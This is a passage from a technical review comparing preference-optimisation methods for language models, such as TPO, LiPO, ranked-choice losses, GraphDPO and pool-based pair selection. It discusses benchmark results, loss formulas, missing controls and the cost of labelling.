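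| 50% | 38.3 | 46.6 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The TPO paper attributes the method's robustness to its imitation of clean gold responses, which seems right. This robustness is an advantage if developers trust their gold responses more than their preference labels. If one unreliable judge chose all three responses, the gold ones would contain errors too.

In the middle row, half of the labels were swapped at random, so they contain no information about which response is better. TPO trained on these labels still beat DPO trained on correct ones, by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. It also won on MMLU-Pro (34.3 against 33.5) and MixEval-Hard (29.1 against 25.4). TPO's lead over DPO in the Base setting therefore doesn't require useful preference data.

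With random labels, TPO is close to plain imitation of the gold responses. DPO's fine-tuned checkpoint had been trained to imitate the same 40,000 responses and scored 39.2 on GSM8K, 7.4 points less than TPO with random labels. The difference must therefore come mainly from how the two runs imitated, and the learning rate is an obvious possible cause. In the 2024 experiments, raising TPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ reduced its MT-Bench score from 6.22 to 1, the lowest possible score.

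Correct labels raised TPO's scores by 4.6 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on Arena-Hard compared with random labels, though random labels may do some harm, which would make the benefit look larger than it is. Fully reversing the labels lowered TPO's GSM8K score by 8.9 points. Reversal would probably have had less effect if the imitation term outweighed the comparison by 200 to 1, as it would with a summed gold term. The size of the drop is therefore some evidence that the training code averages the gold term over tokens.

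### Other ablations

Saeidi and colleagues recommend using the third-ranked response as the preferred one because it did best on Llama 3. They suggest that a larger gap between the gold and preferred responses makes TPO less sensitive to errors by the judge. The evidence for this recommendation is weak, because the fourth-ranked response did best on both chat benchmarks on Mistral. On Llama 3, the third beat the second by only 0.4 points on Arena-Hard, less than the effect of splitting the batch differently.

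They also built a set of 10,000 triples in which the gold and preferred responses had the same score, half a point above the rejected one. TPO did about as well as on ordinary triples:

| Gold and preferred responses | GSM8K | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold scores higher | 52.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 31.2 |
| Equal scores | 51.5 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 32.0 |

So TPO doesn't need a gold response that is better than the preferred one, and developers can keep prompts whose top two responses tie. Saeidi and colleagues also conclude that two different texts work much better than using one text for both roles, as CPO does, but the experiment has no run with one text in both roles. Their CPO results in the Base setting can't substitute for such a run, because CPO started from the damaged checkpoint.

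The paper's other evidence for a conflict inside CPO is that the preferred response became less likely during training, even though the loss includes a term for imitating it. The imitation term was therefore too weak to prevent likelihood displacement in that run. A larger weight on that term might have prevented it without a third response.

TPO-L did slightly better than TPO in most Base runs, but on instruction-tuned Llama 3 it scored 39.4 on Arena-Hard, below TPO's 42.0 with the same responses. TPO-L's results depend heavily on the margin γ. With 40,000 triples, raising γ from 0 to 15 improved GSM8K accuracy but led to longer answers and a much lower Arena-Hard score at the top of the range. MixEval-Hard peaked at γ = 5.4. No single value was best on every benchmark, so the choice of γ partly determines where TPO-L appears to do well.

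Some of the TPO-L figures also look like copying errors. For Mistral-7B, five of the seven scores reported for 40,000 triples match those for 20,000 to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for separately trained models.

### Missing controls and replications

TPO and DPO differ in several ways at once in the 2025 experiments. DPO has an extra training stage, uses a reference model, has no imitation term in its preference loss, and learns from the gold response at a different point. The most useful extra run would add a term to DPO's loss for imitating the same gold responses, because imitation seems to account for most of TPO's lead in the Base setting.

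The 2024 version includes two of the controls suggested earlier, imitation of the gold responses alone and CPO with the gold response as the preferred one, but reports only MT-Bench scores for them. Neither version includes DPO on all three pairs from each triple. All the main comparisons would also need several random seeds, because a change that should have had no effect moved Arena-Hard scores by more than a point.

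These controls would take little compute or effort. In the 2024 experiments, a run took five to eight hours on four A100 GPUs, and Hugging Face's trainer now makes TPO easy to run. Even so, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments.

Later uses of the method are hard to trace by its abbreviation, TPO. *TPO* (2026) presents an unrelated tri-level method for making DPO robust when test data differ from training data. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a method called TPO among its baselines on Llama-3.1-8B, and reports that its own method overtook all of them on TruthfulQA by the end of training. Even if that baseline is Triple Preference Optimization, the result provides little evidence about the value of a third response, because the study tested a different change to DPO, giving some tokens more weight than others.

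## Experiments that vary the number of ranked responses

Training on longer lists of ranked responses usually raises benchmark scores. But the clearest measurement of adding a third response shows only a small gain, and changing the loss often affects scores more than lengthening the list. The TPO experiments could not separate the effect of the third response from the effect of the loss, because Saeidi and colleagues always compared triples and pairs under different losses.

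### LiPO: seven losses on lists of eight

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic test from Google DeepMind, treated alignment as a ranking problem like the one search engines solve. The prompt takes the place of the query, the responses take the place of the documents, and DPO's implicit reward is the ranking score. Research on search had already produced many ranking losses, so the team could compare these on the same lists of responses.

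Two existing alignment methods fit this scheme. RRHF (rank responses to align language models with human feedback) applies a hinge loss to every pair in a list ranked by a reward model. PRO (preference ranking optimisation) uses the Plackett–Luce loss, and the LiPO study treats it as equivalent to the ranking form of DPO.

The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering the helpfulness prompts in Anthropic's dialogue data, then sampled eight responses to each prompt. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, compared each response with the others, and the response's label was its average probability of winning. Every loss used the same β (0.05), batch size and learning rate.

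The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google model acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's answer to the dataset's target answer, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Loss | What it fits | Summaries, % | Dialogue, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Each label separately | 39.9 ± 1.2 | 22.0 ± 0.9 |
| Pointwise logistic | Each label separately | 49.3 ± 1.3 | 25.7 ± 0.9 |
| Softmax | The labels as shares of a total | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 28.9 ± 1.0 |
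| Hinge (SLiC) | All pairs | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 42.1 ± 1.0 |
| DPO | All pairs | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO (PRO) | The full ranking | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
| LiPO-λ | All pairs, weighted | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

The Plackett–Luce form of DPO did no better than ordinary DPO trained on all pairs, although by the efficiency figures given earlier, a ranking loss should extract about 13% more information from eight equally good responses. LiPO-λ led clearly on dialogue, but on summaries its interval overlaps with DPO's.

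### How the lambda weights work

LiPO-λ adds up the DPO losses of all pairs, but multiplies each by a weight:

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|

G is the response's gain, 2^label − 1. D is log(1 + rank), where rank is the response's current position according to the policy's implicit rewards. A pair gets a large weight if the labels are far apart and swapping the two responses would change the top of the list.

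Three responses with labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have gains of 0.87, 0.41 and 0.07. With base-2 logarithms, 1/D is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Another base would multiply all the weights by the same factor.

| Pair | Weight if the policy ranks A, B, C | Weight if the policy ranks B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.10 |

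In the middle column, most of the weight is on keeping the worst response out of first place. When the policy wrongly ranks B first, the weight on B over C almost quadruples, because B is then in the position that matters most. The weights therefore change during training even though the labels stay fixed.

The gain also reflects how strongly one response is preferred to another, which a plain ranking discards. Liu, Qin and colleagues compare a list of responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with a list labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The Plackett–Luce loss is the same for both lists, but with the lambda weights, the comparison between the best and worst responses counts about 50 times as much in the first as in the second.

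LiPO-λ differs from DPO even with two responses. The rank factor is then constant, but the gain still gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in score. Both methods had the same eight responses, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO comes from using score values and positions. Holding either the gain difference or the rank factor constant gave worse results than using both.

### LiPO's results for longer lists

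Liu, Qin and colleagues also varied the list size from two to eight on the summarisation task. Most losses did better with more than two responses, including ordinary DPO applied to all the pairs. Only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew. The prompts and the labelling model stayed the same, but longer lists provided more responses and comparisons to train on, so the results reflect the extra data as well as the list format.

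LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on dialogue shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0 when the policy was scaled up to 11 billion parameters. Its lead on summaries was 1.4 points, about the same as with the smaller policy, and the intervals overlapped on both tasks. Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ among the smaller models. They saw one answer from each of three models and picked LiPO-λ's summary 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett–Luce DPO's 16%. For dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%, with the remaining cases undecided.

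Another experiment used the OpenAssistant dataset, with exactly three human-ranked responses per prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons against the target answers, while DPO on all pairs won 25.5% and Plackett–Luce DPO won 23.5%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts. Rankings contain no scores, so the responses were given evenly spaced labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. All three methods received three responses per prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what the third response added.

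### From two responses to three

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports separate results for two, three and five responses. Its framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), turns statistical models of how people choose from a set into losses. The multinomial logit version is the Plackett–Luce loss stopped after the top one or two choices. With two responses, this version is identical to DPO.

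The other version uses a model called Mallows-RMJ, in which the probability of choosing a response depends on its rank and not on the size of its score. For one pair the loss is

w(x) · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w))

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. The weight w(x) is larger for prompts on which the model's token probabilities are more concentrated. The loss can never exceed w(x), however badly the policy ranks the pair, and its gradient is greatest when the two implicit rewards are equal. Unlike DPO, it therefore puts little weight on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, which may include mislabelled ones.

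Tang and Feng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a separate reward model. The pairwise runs used the best and the worst. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the correction for length, and on Arena-Hard:

| Loss | Responses and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
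| DPO | Two, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Logit | Five, best one chosen | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Logit | Five, top two ranked | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | Two, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Three, best one chosen | 40.3 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | Three, all ranked | 39.6 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| Mallows | Five, top two ranked | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| Mallows | Five, all ranked | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

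The Mallows rows isolate the step from two responses to three, because the loss belongs to the same family throughout. The intervals below are a calculation from the published errors that treats the two models' results as independent:

| Change from two responses to three | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of three | +1.0 (0.2 to 1.7) | +1.8 (−2.9 to 6.4) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.0) |
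| Ranking all three | +0.2 (−0.5 to 1.0) | +0.9 (−3.7 to 5.6) | +0.4 (−2.6 to 3.4) |

Five of the six intervals include zero. The intervals are probably a little too wide because both models answered the same questions, but they also leave out variation between training runs, which changed Arena-Hard scores by more than a point in the TPO experiments. A third response could add a point or two here, or it could make no difference.

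Tang and Feng write that three responses bring a significant improvement over pairs. This is true of raw win rates when the baseline is DPO, but that comparison also changes the loss. Replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss, still on two responses, raised the raw AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.5 points. Using the top two of five responses added another 4.3. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from changing the loss alone.

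The logit rows better isolate the effect of longer lists, because their loss reduces to DPO when there are only two responses. Choosing the best of five responses raised the raw score by almost eight points and Arena-Hard by three, but did not change the length-corrected score. Longer answers may therefore explain much of the gain. The benefit also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9 and the two logit versions scored 25.1 and 24.9. The Mallows loss scored 27.4 with two responses and 25.8 with the top two of five.

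Results on other starting models were also mixed. The Mallows loss with the top two of five responses beat DPO by 6.3 points after length correction on Mistral-7B-Instruct, but scored 2.4 points lower than DPO on Gemma-2-9B.

Tang and Feng also trained DPO on all seven pairs implied by ranking the top two of five responses. The resulting model scored 33.0 after length correction and 29.6 on Arena-Hard, well below DPO trained on the single best-against-worst pair. LiPO, however, found that DPO gained from using more pairs. Tang and Feng's seven-pair run took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary DPO and 3.5 for the ranked losses. The model probably received many more updates than the others, so overtraining is a more likely cause of its low scores than any defect in pairs.

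The five-response runs also differed from the two-response runs in training time. Tang and Feng explain that longer lists leave room for fewer prompts in a batch, so the number of updates may have changed with the list size.

### Pairs and rankings with equal updates

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared pairwise and Plackett–Luce DPO with the same number of updates. They collected answers to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts from five model set-ups, ranging from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to one with 1.5 billion. A reward model ranked the five answers to each prompt. They kept only prompts where the scores of neighbouring answers differed by at least half a point, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing.

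The batch sizes were chosen to equalise the number of updates. A list of five responses contains ten pairs, so each ranked update covered 16 lists and each pairwise update covered 160 pairs. One pass therefore took about 105 updates with either loss, and both losses used the same prompts, responses and labels. This largely avoids the problem in Tang and Feng's all-pairs run.

The main measure was Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the trained model's probabilities match the reward model's ranking of the test answers. The researchers averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. The scores below are means of five runs.

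| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

The ranking loss did slightly better than training on pairs at every model size. Its leads of 0.0135 on the smallest model and 0.005 on the largest are each about six times the standard error of the difference. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead is about the size of the standard errors. Statistical theory predicts a small advantage, because splitting a ranking of five into pairs keeps about 92% of its information.

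Both methods learnt from all five responses, so this experiment tests the loss, not the number of responses. Haldar and colleagues also varied the number of ranked responses on the 1.5B model. Longer rankings improved both the correlation and the model's ability to identify the best answer, but each added response also increased the amount of training text and the number of labels.

The last two rows of the table use the paper's own method, f-RPO. It raises the implicit rewards of high-ranked responses and lowers those of low-ranked ones, with weights that depend on rank. For three responses and the total-variation version, the loss is

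½ · [−(2/3) σ(r̂₁) − (1/9) σ(r̂₂) + (7/9) σ(r̂₃)]

At the start of training, this pushes the three responses in nearly the same proportions as the Plackett–Luce loss does. The two differ later because each term here depends on one response's reward and σ flattens out at both ends, so a response whose reward is already very high or low has little further influence. With only two responses, the method becomes an existing kind of pairwise training. Haldar and colleagues count KTO as a special case of the total-variation version.

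Changing the ranked loss in this way improved the correlation far more than changing from pairs to rankings did. On the 0.5B model, reverse KL scored 0.052 higher than Plackett–Luce DPO, which had scored 0.0135 higher than training on pairs. However, all methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.1, and tuning each method separately might change their order.

A model that ranks fixed answers better doesn't necessarily write better ones, as Chen and colleagues found for DPO. Haldar and colleagues tested the models' own answers on AlpacaEval, but only for the ranked methods, so the only evidence that rankings work better than pairs is the correlation results. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Plackett–Luce DPO's answers beat those of the untrained Llama 8B model 48.6% of the time, so training on rankings brought no visible benefit there. The total-variation version of f-RPO won 55.3%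 of the time.

### Graded targets

Sun and colleagues' listwise DPO with preference mixing replaces the ranking with a target share pᵢ for each response. A softmax over the list converts the policy's implicit rewards r̂ᵢ into shares Pᵢ = exp r̂ᵢ / Σⱼ exp r̂ⱼ. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σᵢ pᵢ log Pᵢ.

The target can combine several criteria. Suppose three responses get shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from judges' helpfulness scores, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 from their honesty scores. With equal weights, the combined target is 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the second response has the largest share even though the first is rated more helpful. At the start of training, each response has a share of one third. The loss then pushes the first two up by 0.07 and 0.12 and the third down by 0.18, each multiplied by β. Unlike DPO's loss on consistently labelled pairs, this loss stops widening the gaps between responses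 once the policy's shares match the target.

Sun and colleagues compared the method with DPO and SimPO on six multiple-choice tests. The scores are average accuracies:

| Starting model | SimPO | DPO | Listwise DPO with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B Instruct | 43.7 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 1.8B Chat | 36.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3-8B Instruct | 59.2 | 58.4 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 60.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

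The gain on the Llama 8B model comes mostly from two tests. Accuracy was 10.1 points higher than with DPO on ARC and 12.8 points higher on WSC273, a set of 273 questions about ambiguous pronouns, but half a point lower on MMLU. General chat preference data have no obvious connection with pronouns, and these tests don't measure the quality of written answers.

The method differs from DPO in its number of responses, graded targets and mixture of criteria, so the table doesn't show which of these caused the gain. LiPO's results are a reason for caution, because its softmax loss has the same form as this method's and did much worse than DPO on all pairs. The two studies built their targets differently and used different tests, which may explain the disagreement.

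### Lists of right and wrong answers

Mathematics and programming tasks replace the judge with an answer key or a set of unit tests. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, designed GraphDPO for such data, where many responses have the same label. GraphDPO groups equal responses together and compares each response only with those in worse groups. If a list has two right answers and two wrong ones, each right answer gets the loss

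−log [exp r̂ / (exp r̂ + sum of exp r̂ over the wrong answers)]

No term compares the right answers with each other. For a single right answer and a single wrong one, this is DPO's loss.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B online, with eight new responses to each prompt. DPO used the best and worst of the eight. The GraphDPO figures below are from runs without the optional gold solutions. Each entry gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over several seeds.

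| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| PRO | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| MPO | 90.0 ± 0.4 | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

PRO, which ranks all eight responses, beat DPO by 1.8 points on GSM8K but not clearly on the other two tests, so ranking more responses helped little by itself. GraphDPO, which also learned from eight responses, beat PRO by a larger margin of 3.6 to 5.1 points.

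Liu, Sun and colleagues also varied the number of responses on GSM8K. Some runs added a verified solution, which the loss compares with worse responses:

| Generated responses | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gold solution | 88.8 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
| With gold solution | 91.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

Most of the gain comes between two responses and four. One simple explanation, unrelated to richer rankings, is that longer lists more often contain both a right and a wrong response. The model learns from a pair only if one response is right and the other wrong. If each response is independently right 80% of the time, roughly the starting model's accuracy, 32% of prompts give such a pair. The share with at least one right and one wrong response rises to 48% with three responses, 59% with four and 83% with eight. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so these figures are only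 illustrative, but the share clearly rises with list length. A pairwise method could get much of this benefit by picking one right and one wrong response from the same list.

DPO chose from eight responses and scored 87.1, but GraphDPO scored 88.8 with only two, even though its preference term is then the same as DPO's. Something other than the preference term must have raised GraphDPO's score, perhaps the extra penalty for moving away from the reference model, or chance. The same cause may explain part of GraphDPO's lead over DPO in the main table.

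The two-response run with a gold solution resembles a TPO triple, because it trains on two generated answers and one better example. Unlike TPO's loss, however, its loss compares the gold solution directly with the wrong answers. The gold solution added 3.0 points with two generated responses but only 0.3 points with eight, so it was most useful when the list was short.

The starting model scored 32.8% on MATH-500, and supervised fine-tuning alone raised this to 54.8%. The starting score is low for a model built for mathematical reasoning, which suggests that the model had problems finishing or formatting its answers. Some of the later gains may come from fixing these problems, though that would not by itself explain the differences between preference losses.

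MPO (multi-preference optimisation) splits the responses into a preferred set and a rejected set and contrasts the two. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) claims that the method's alignment bias falls in proportion to 1/√n for n responses per prompt. At that rate, going from two responses to three would reduce the bias by 18%, and going from two to eight would halve it. An average of independent samples usually becomes more precise at the same rate, but the quality of answers won't necessarily improve by as much. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests, MPO with eight responses beat DPO by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH-500, but scored 0.6 lower on APPS.

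### Ties: a third label instead of a third response

A pair of responses can have three outcomes if the judge may call it a tie. This adds information without adding a response. A standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, due to Rao and Kupper, requires a response to lead by a threshold α before it counts as better. If d is the score of A minus the score of B,

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

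With α = 0.5, two responses with equal scores tie 24% of the time and each wins 38% of the time. If one response scores 2 higher, the chance of a tie falls to 11%. The loss on a tie label is therefore 1.41 when the scores are equal and 2.24 when they differ by 2, so training on that label pulls the scores together. DPO has no tie label, so a tied pair must be either dropped or given an arbitrary winner.

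*TODO* (2025) applies a threshold model of this kind to DPO and reports better preference modelling than ordinary DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, both on data like the training set and on other data. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested the Rao–Kupper model and a similar one on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the training data harmed ordinary DPO, which had to treat one response as the winner, but it did not harm the versions with a tie label. The ties also kept the policy closer to its reference model.

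GraphDPO ignores comparisons between equally good answers, so their scores can diverge without penalty, whereas the Rao–Kupper loss would bring them closer again. Ignoring ties is still better than inventing an order. With two right answers and one wrong one, the Plackett–Luce loss initially pushes the right answer listed first up by 0.67 and the other by only 0.17, while GraphDPO pushes both up equally.

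Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute GraphDPO's lead over PRO and LiPO partly to this treatment of ties. The argument works for PRO but is less convincing for LiPO, whose published loss already skips ties because it includes only pairs with different labels. GraphDPO's lead of 2.8 points over LiPO on GSM8K must come from something else, unless the researchers' version of LiPO forced tied answers into an order.

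Answers in GSM8K and MATH-500 are labelled only right or wrong, so a longer list adds examples but no more levels of quality. APPS allows more levels, because a program can pass some tests but not others. Even on APPS, only 17.8% of prompts produced three or more levels among eight responses from the starting model. On most prompts, GraphDPO was therefore learning from two groups of answers rather than a long ranking.

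The studies differ most in what they held equal, which determines what each result can say about extra responses:

| Study | List sizes | Held equal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Qin and colleagues, loss comparison | 8 | Prompts, responses, labels, settings | Plackett–Luce no better than all pairs; weighting by score and position helps |
| Liu, Qin and colleagues, list-size test | 2 to 8 | Prompts, labelling model | Most losses gain from more than two responses; only LiPO-λ gains steadily |
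| Tang and Feng | 2, 3, 5 | Prompts, reward model; updates may differ | Two to three: mostly within error; larger gain from the new loss |
| Haldar and colleagues | 5 in the pairwise comparison | Prompts, responses, labels, updates | Rankings slightly ahead of pairs on correlation; larger gain from the new loss |
| Sun and colleagues | Several against 2 | Starting model | Average accuracy 1 to 5 points above DPO; cause not separable |
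| Liu, Sun and colleagues, main comparison | 8 generated; DPO trains on 2 of them | Prompts, number of generated responses | Full ranking adds 1.8 points on GSM8K; GraphDPO's loss adds 3.6 more |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues, list-size test | 2, 4, 6, 8 | Starting model, loss | 3.3 points from two to four, 0.4 from four to eight |
| *TODO* and the study of DPO with ties | 2, with a tie label | Number of responses per comparison | Tied pairs become usable without a third response |

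## Extra responses as a pool for choosing pairs

A developer can also use extra responses without changing the loss, by generating and scoring several and then training on a single pair. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from four models, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

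| Starting model | Before DPO | Best against worst of two | Best against worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Every run trained DPO on only two responses per prompt, but choosing those two from a pool of five instead of a pool of two added between 0.9 and 13.4 points. In Tang and Feng's experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five responses instead of two in the Mallows loss added at most 2.7 points. Their two-response baseline already used the best and worst of five responses, so it too benefited from the larger pool.

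Choosing the best and worst responses from a larger pool widens the average gap between their scores. For any three scores, the three pairwise gaps add up to twice the distance between the highest and the lowest, so the best and worst of three random responses are on average 1.5 times as far apart as two random responses. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 1.7 with three, 2.3 with five and 5.5 with 200.

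### Where best against worst fails

A larger pool soon stops helping if developers always pair the best response with the worst. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with five responses, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings, for all four starting models. They then repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt:

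| Rejected response | Score with the best of 400 as preferred | Score with the preferred response 2 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 | – |

Pairs of two good responses did worst, which fits the idea that the gap between the responses matters. But rejecting the worst response also scored at least 7 points lower than rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean. Xiao and colleagues call that position crucial. The table only partly supports this, because when the best response was the preferred one, rejecting an average response scored within a point of rejecting one at that position.

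They attribute the failure of the extreme pairs to overfitting, because those pairs produced the lowest training loss without producing the best model. Their mathematical argument for this is weak. They put the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and conclude that a very large gap leaves little to learn. But the rewards in the DPO loss are implicit rewards, which are zero for every response when training starts. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken or off-topic, so rejecting it teaches the model little about the difference between a good answer and an ordinary one.

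Their practical rule is to use the best of all the responses as the preferred response and the worst of five random ones as the rejected response. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response scoring two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 below. With this rule, scores rose on all four models as the pool grew from five to 200 responses, except for a slight drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the end.

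The gains are small for the effort. The best score in the first column of the table, 49.1, is 3.9 points above Xiao and colleagues' own five-response baseline but needed 80 times as many responses. It is only 0.9 points above the 48.2 that SimPO's developers reported for DPO with five responses. Most of the value of a pool seems to come from the first few extra responses.

### What the labels cost

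Scoring hundreds of responses per prompt is practical with a reward model but not with people. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) points out that the best-against-worst rule needs a label for every response in the pool. Its method instead generates many responses and uses an algorithm to select a small subset whose members are typical of the whole pool but differ from one another. The annotator scores only that subset, and its best and worst members form the pair.

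Even machine labels were expensive in 2024. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives the costs of a project that ran six rounds of training, each with five new responses to each of 100,000 prompts. Per round, generating the responses cost about $6,000, having GPT-4 score them cost about $34,000, and training cost less than either. Each response therefore cost about 1.2 cents to generate and 6.8 cents to score, even though GPT-4 scored all five responses to a prompt in one query.

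For a fixed labelling budget, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with a small predicted reward margin, and to spend more of the budget in the early rounds of training. This is compatible with the evidence for wide gaps, because Xiao and colleagues had already scored every response and were choosing what to train on. Before anyone has labelled a pair, a small predicted margin means that the result is uncertain, so the label is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between responses two points apart carries 42% as much information about their scores as one between responses with equal scores. The labelling study used a synthetic judge and counted every pair equally against the budget, although people probably take longer over close pairs.

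*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied how to build test sets for reward models. It varied the number of responses per prompt while holding the number of pairwise comparisons fixed, and measured how well a reward model's accuracy on the test set predicted the quality of the resulting policy. When the policy picked the highest-scoring of several answers, more responses per prompt improved this prediction, but with a limited budget the benefit quickly diminished. When PPO trained the policy, more responses brought no significant advantage. The labels were simulated, and a good test set is not necessarily a good training set, so this is only indirect evidence on whether to label more responses or more prompts for DPO.

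Putting three equally good responses in order takes an average of 2.67 pairwise comparisons, but by the earlier calculation the finished ranking is worth only 2.33 independent comparisons. Ranking by comparing pairs therefore yields slightly less information per comparison than labelling separate pairs.

One recent project suggests that reading time limits how many responses people can compare. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars spent about a year building training data based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. Their software showed answers from three models side by side. The team considered including more models but decided against it because comparing more answers, which were often long, was too demanding.

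The scholars marked each of the three answers as great, acceptable or unacceptable rather than ranking them, and wrote or edited a better response when at least one was unacceptable. The team then paired unacceptable answers with these better responses, producing about 5,400 pairs. The three answers were used to find prompts on which models did badly, not to train with a ranking loss or to pair the best answer against the worst.

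### The gap against the quality of the better response

Pools and judges would matter less if developers could more easily produce pairs with a reliable gap in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that this gap, the delta, drives improvement. If so, a model could learn from two responses that are both worse than its own.

The researchers first tested this with a feature they could count, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response, more than in any of the training responses below.

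| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses and far past both. The DPO model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis but also shows its danger, since nothing in the pairs showed how many headings were enough.

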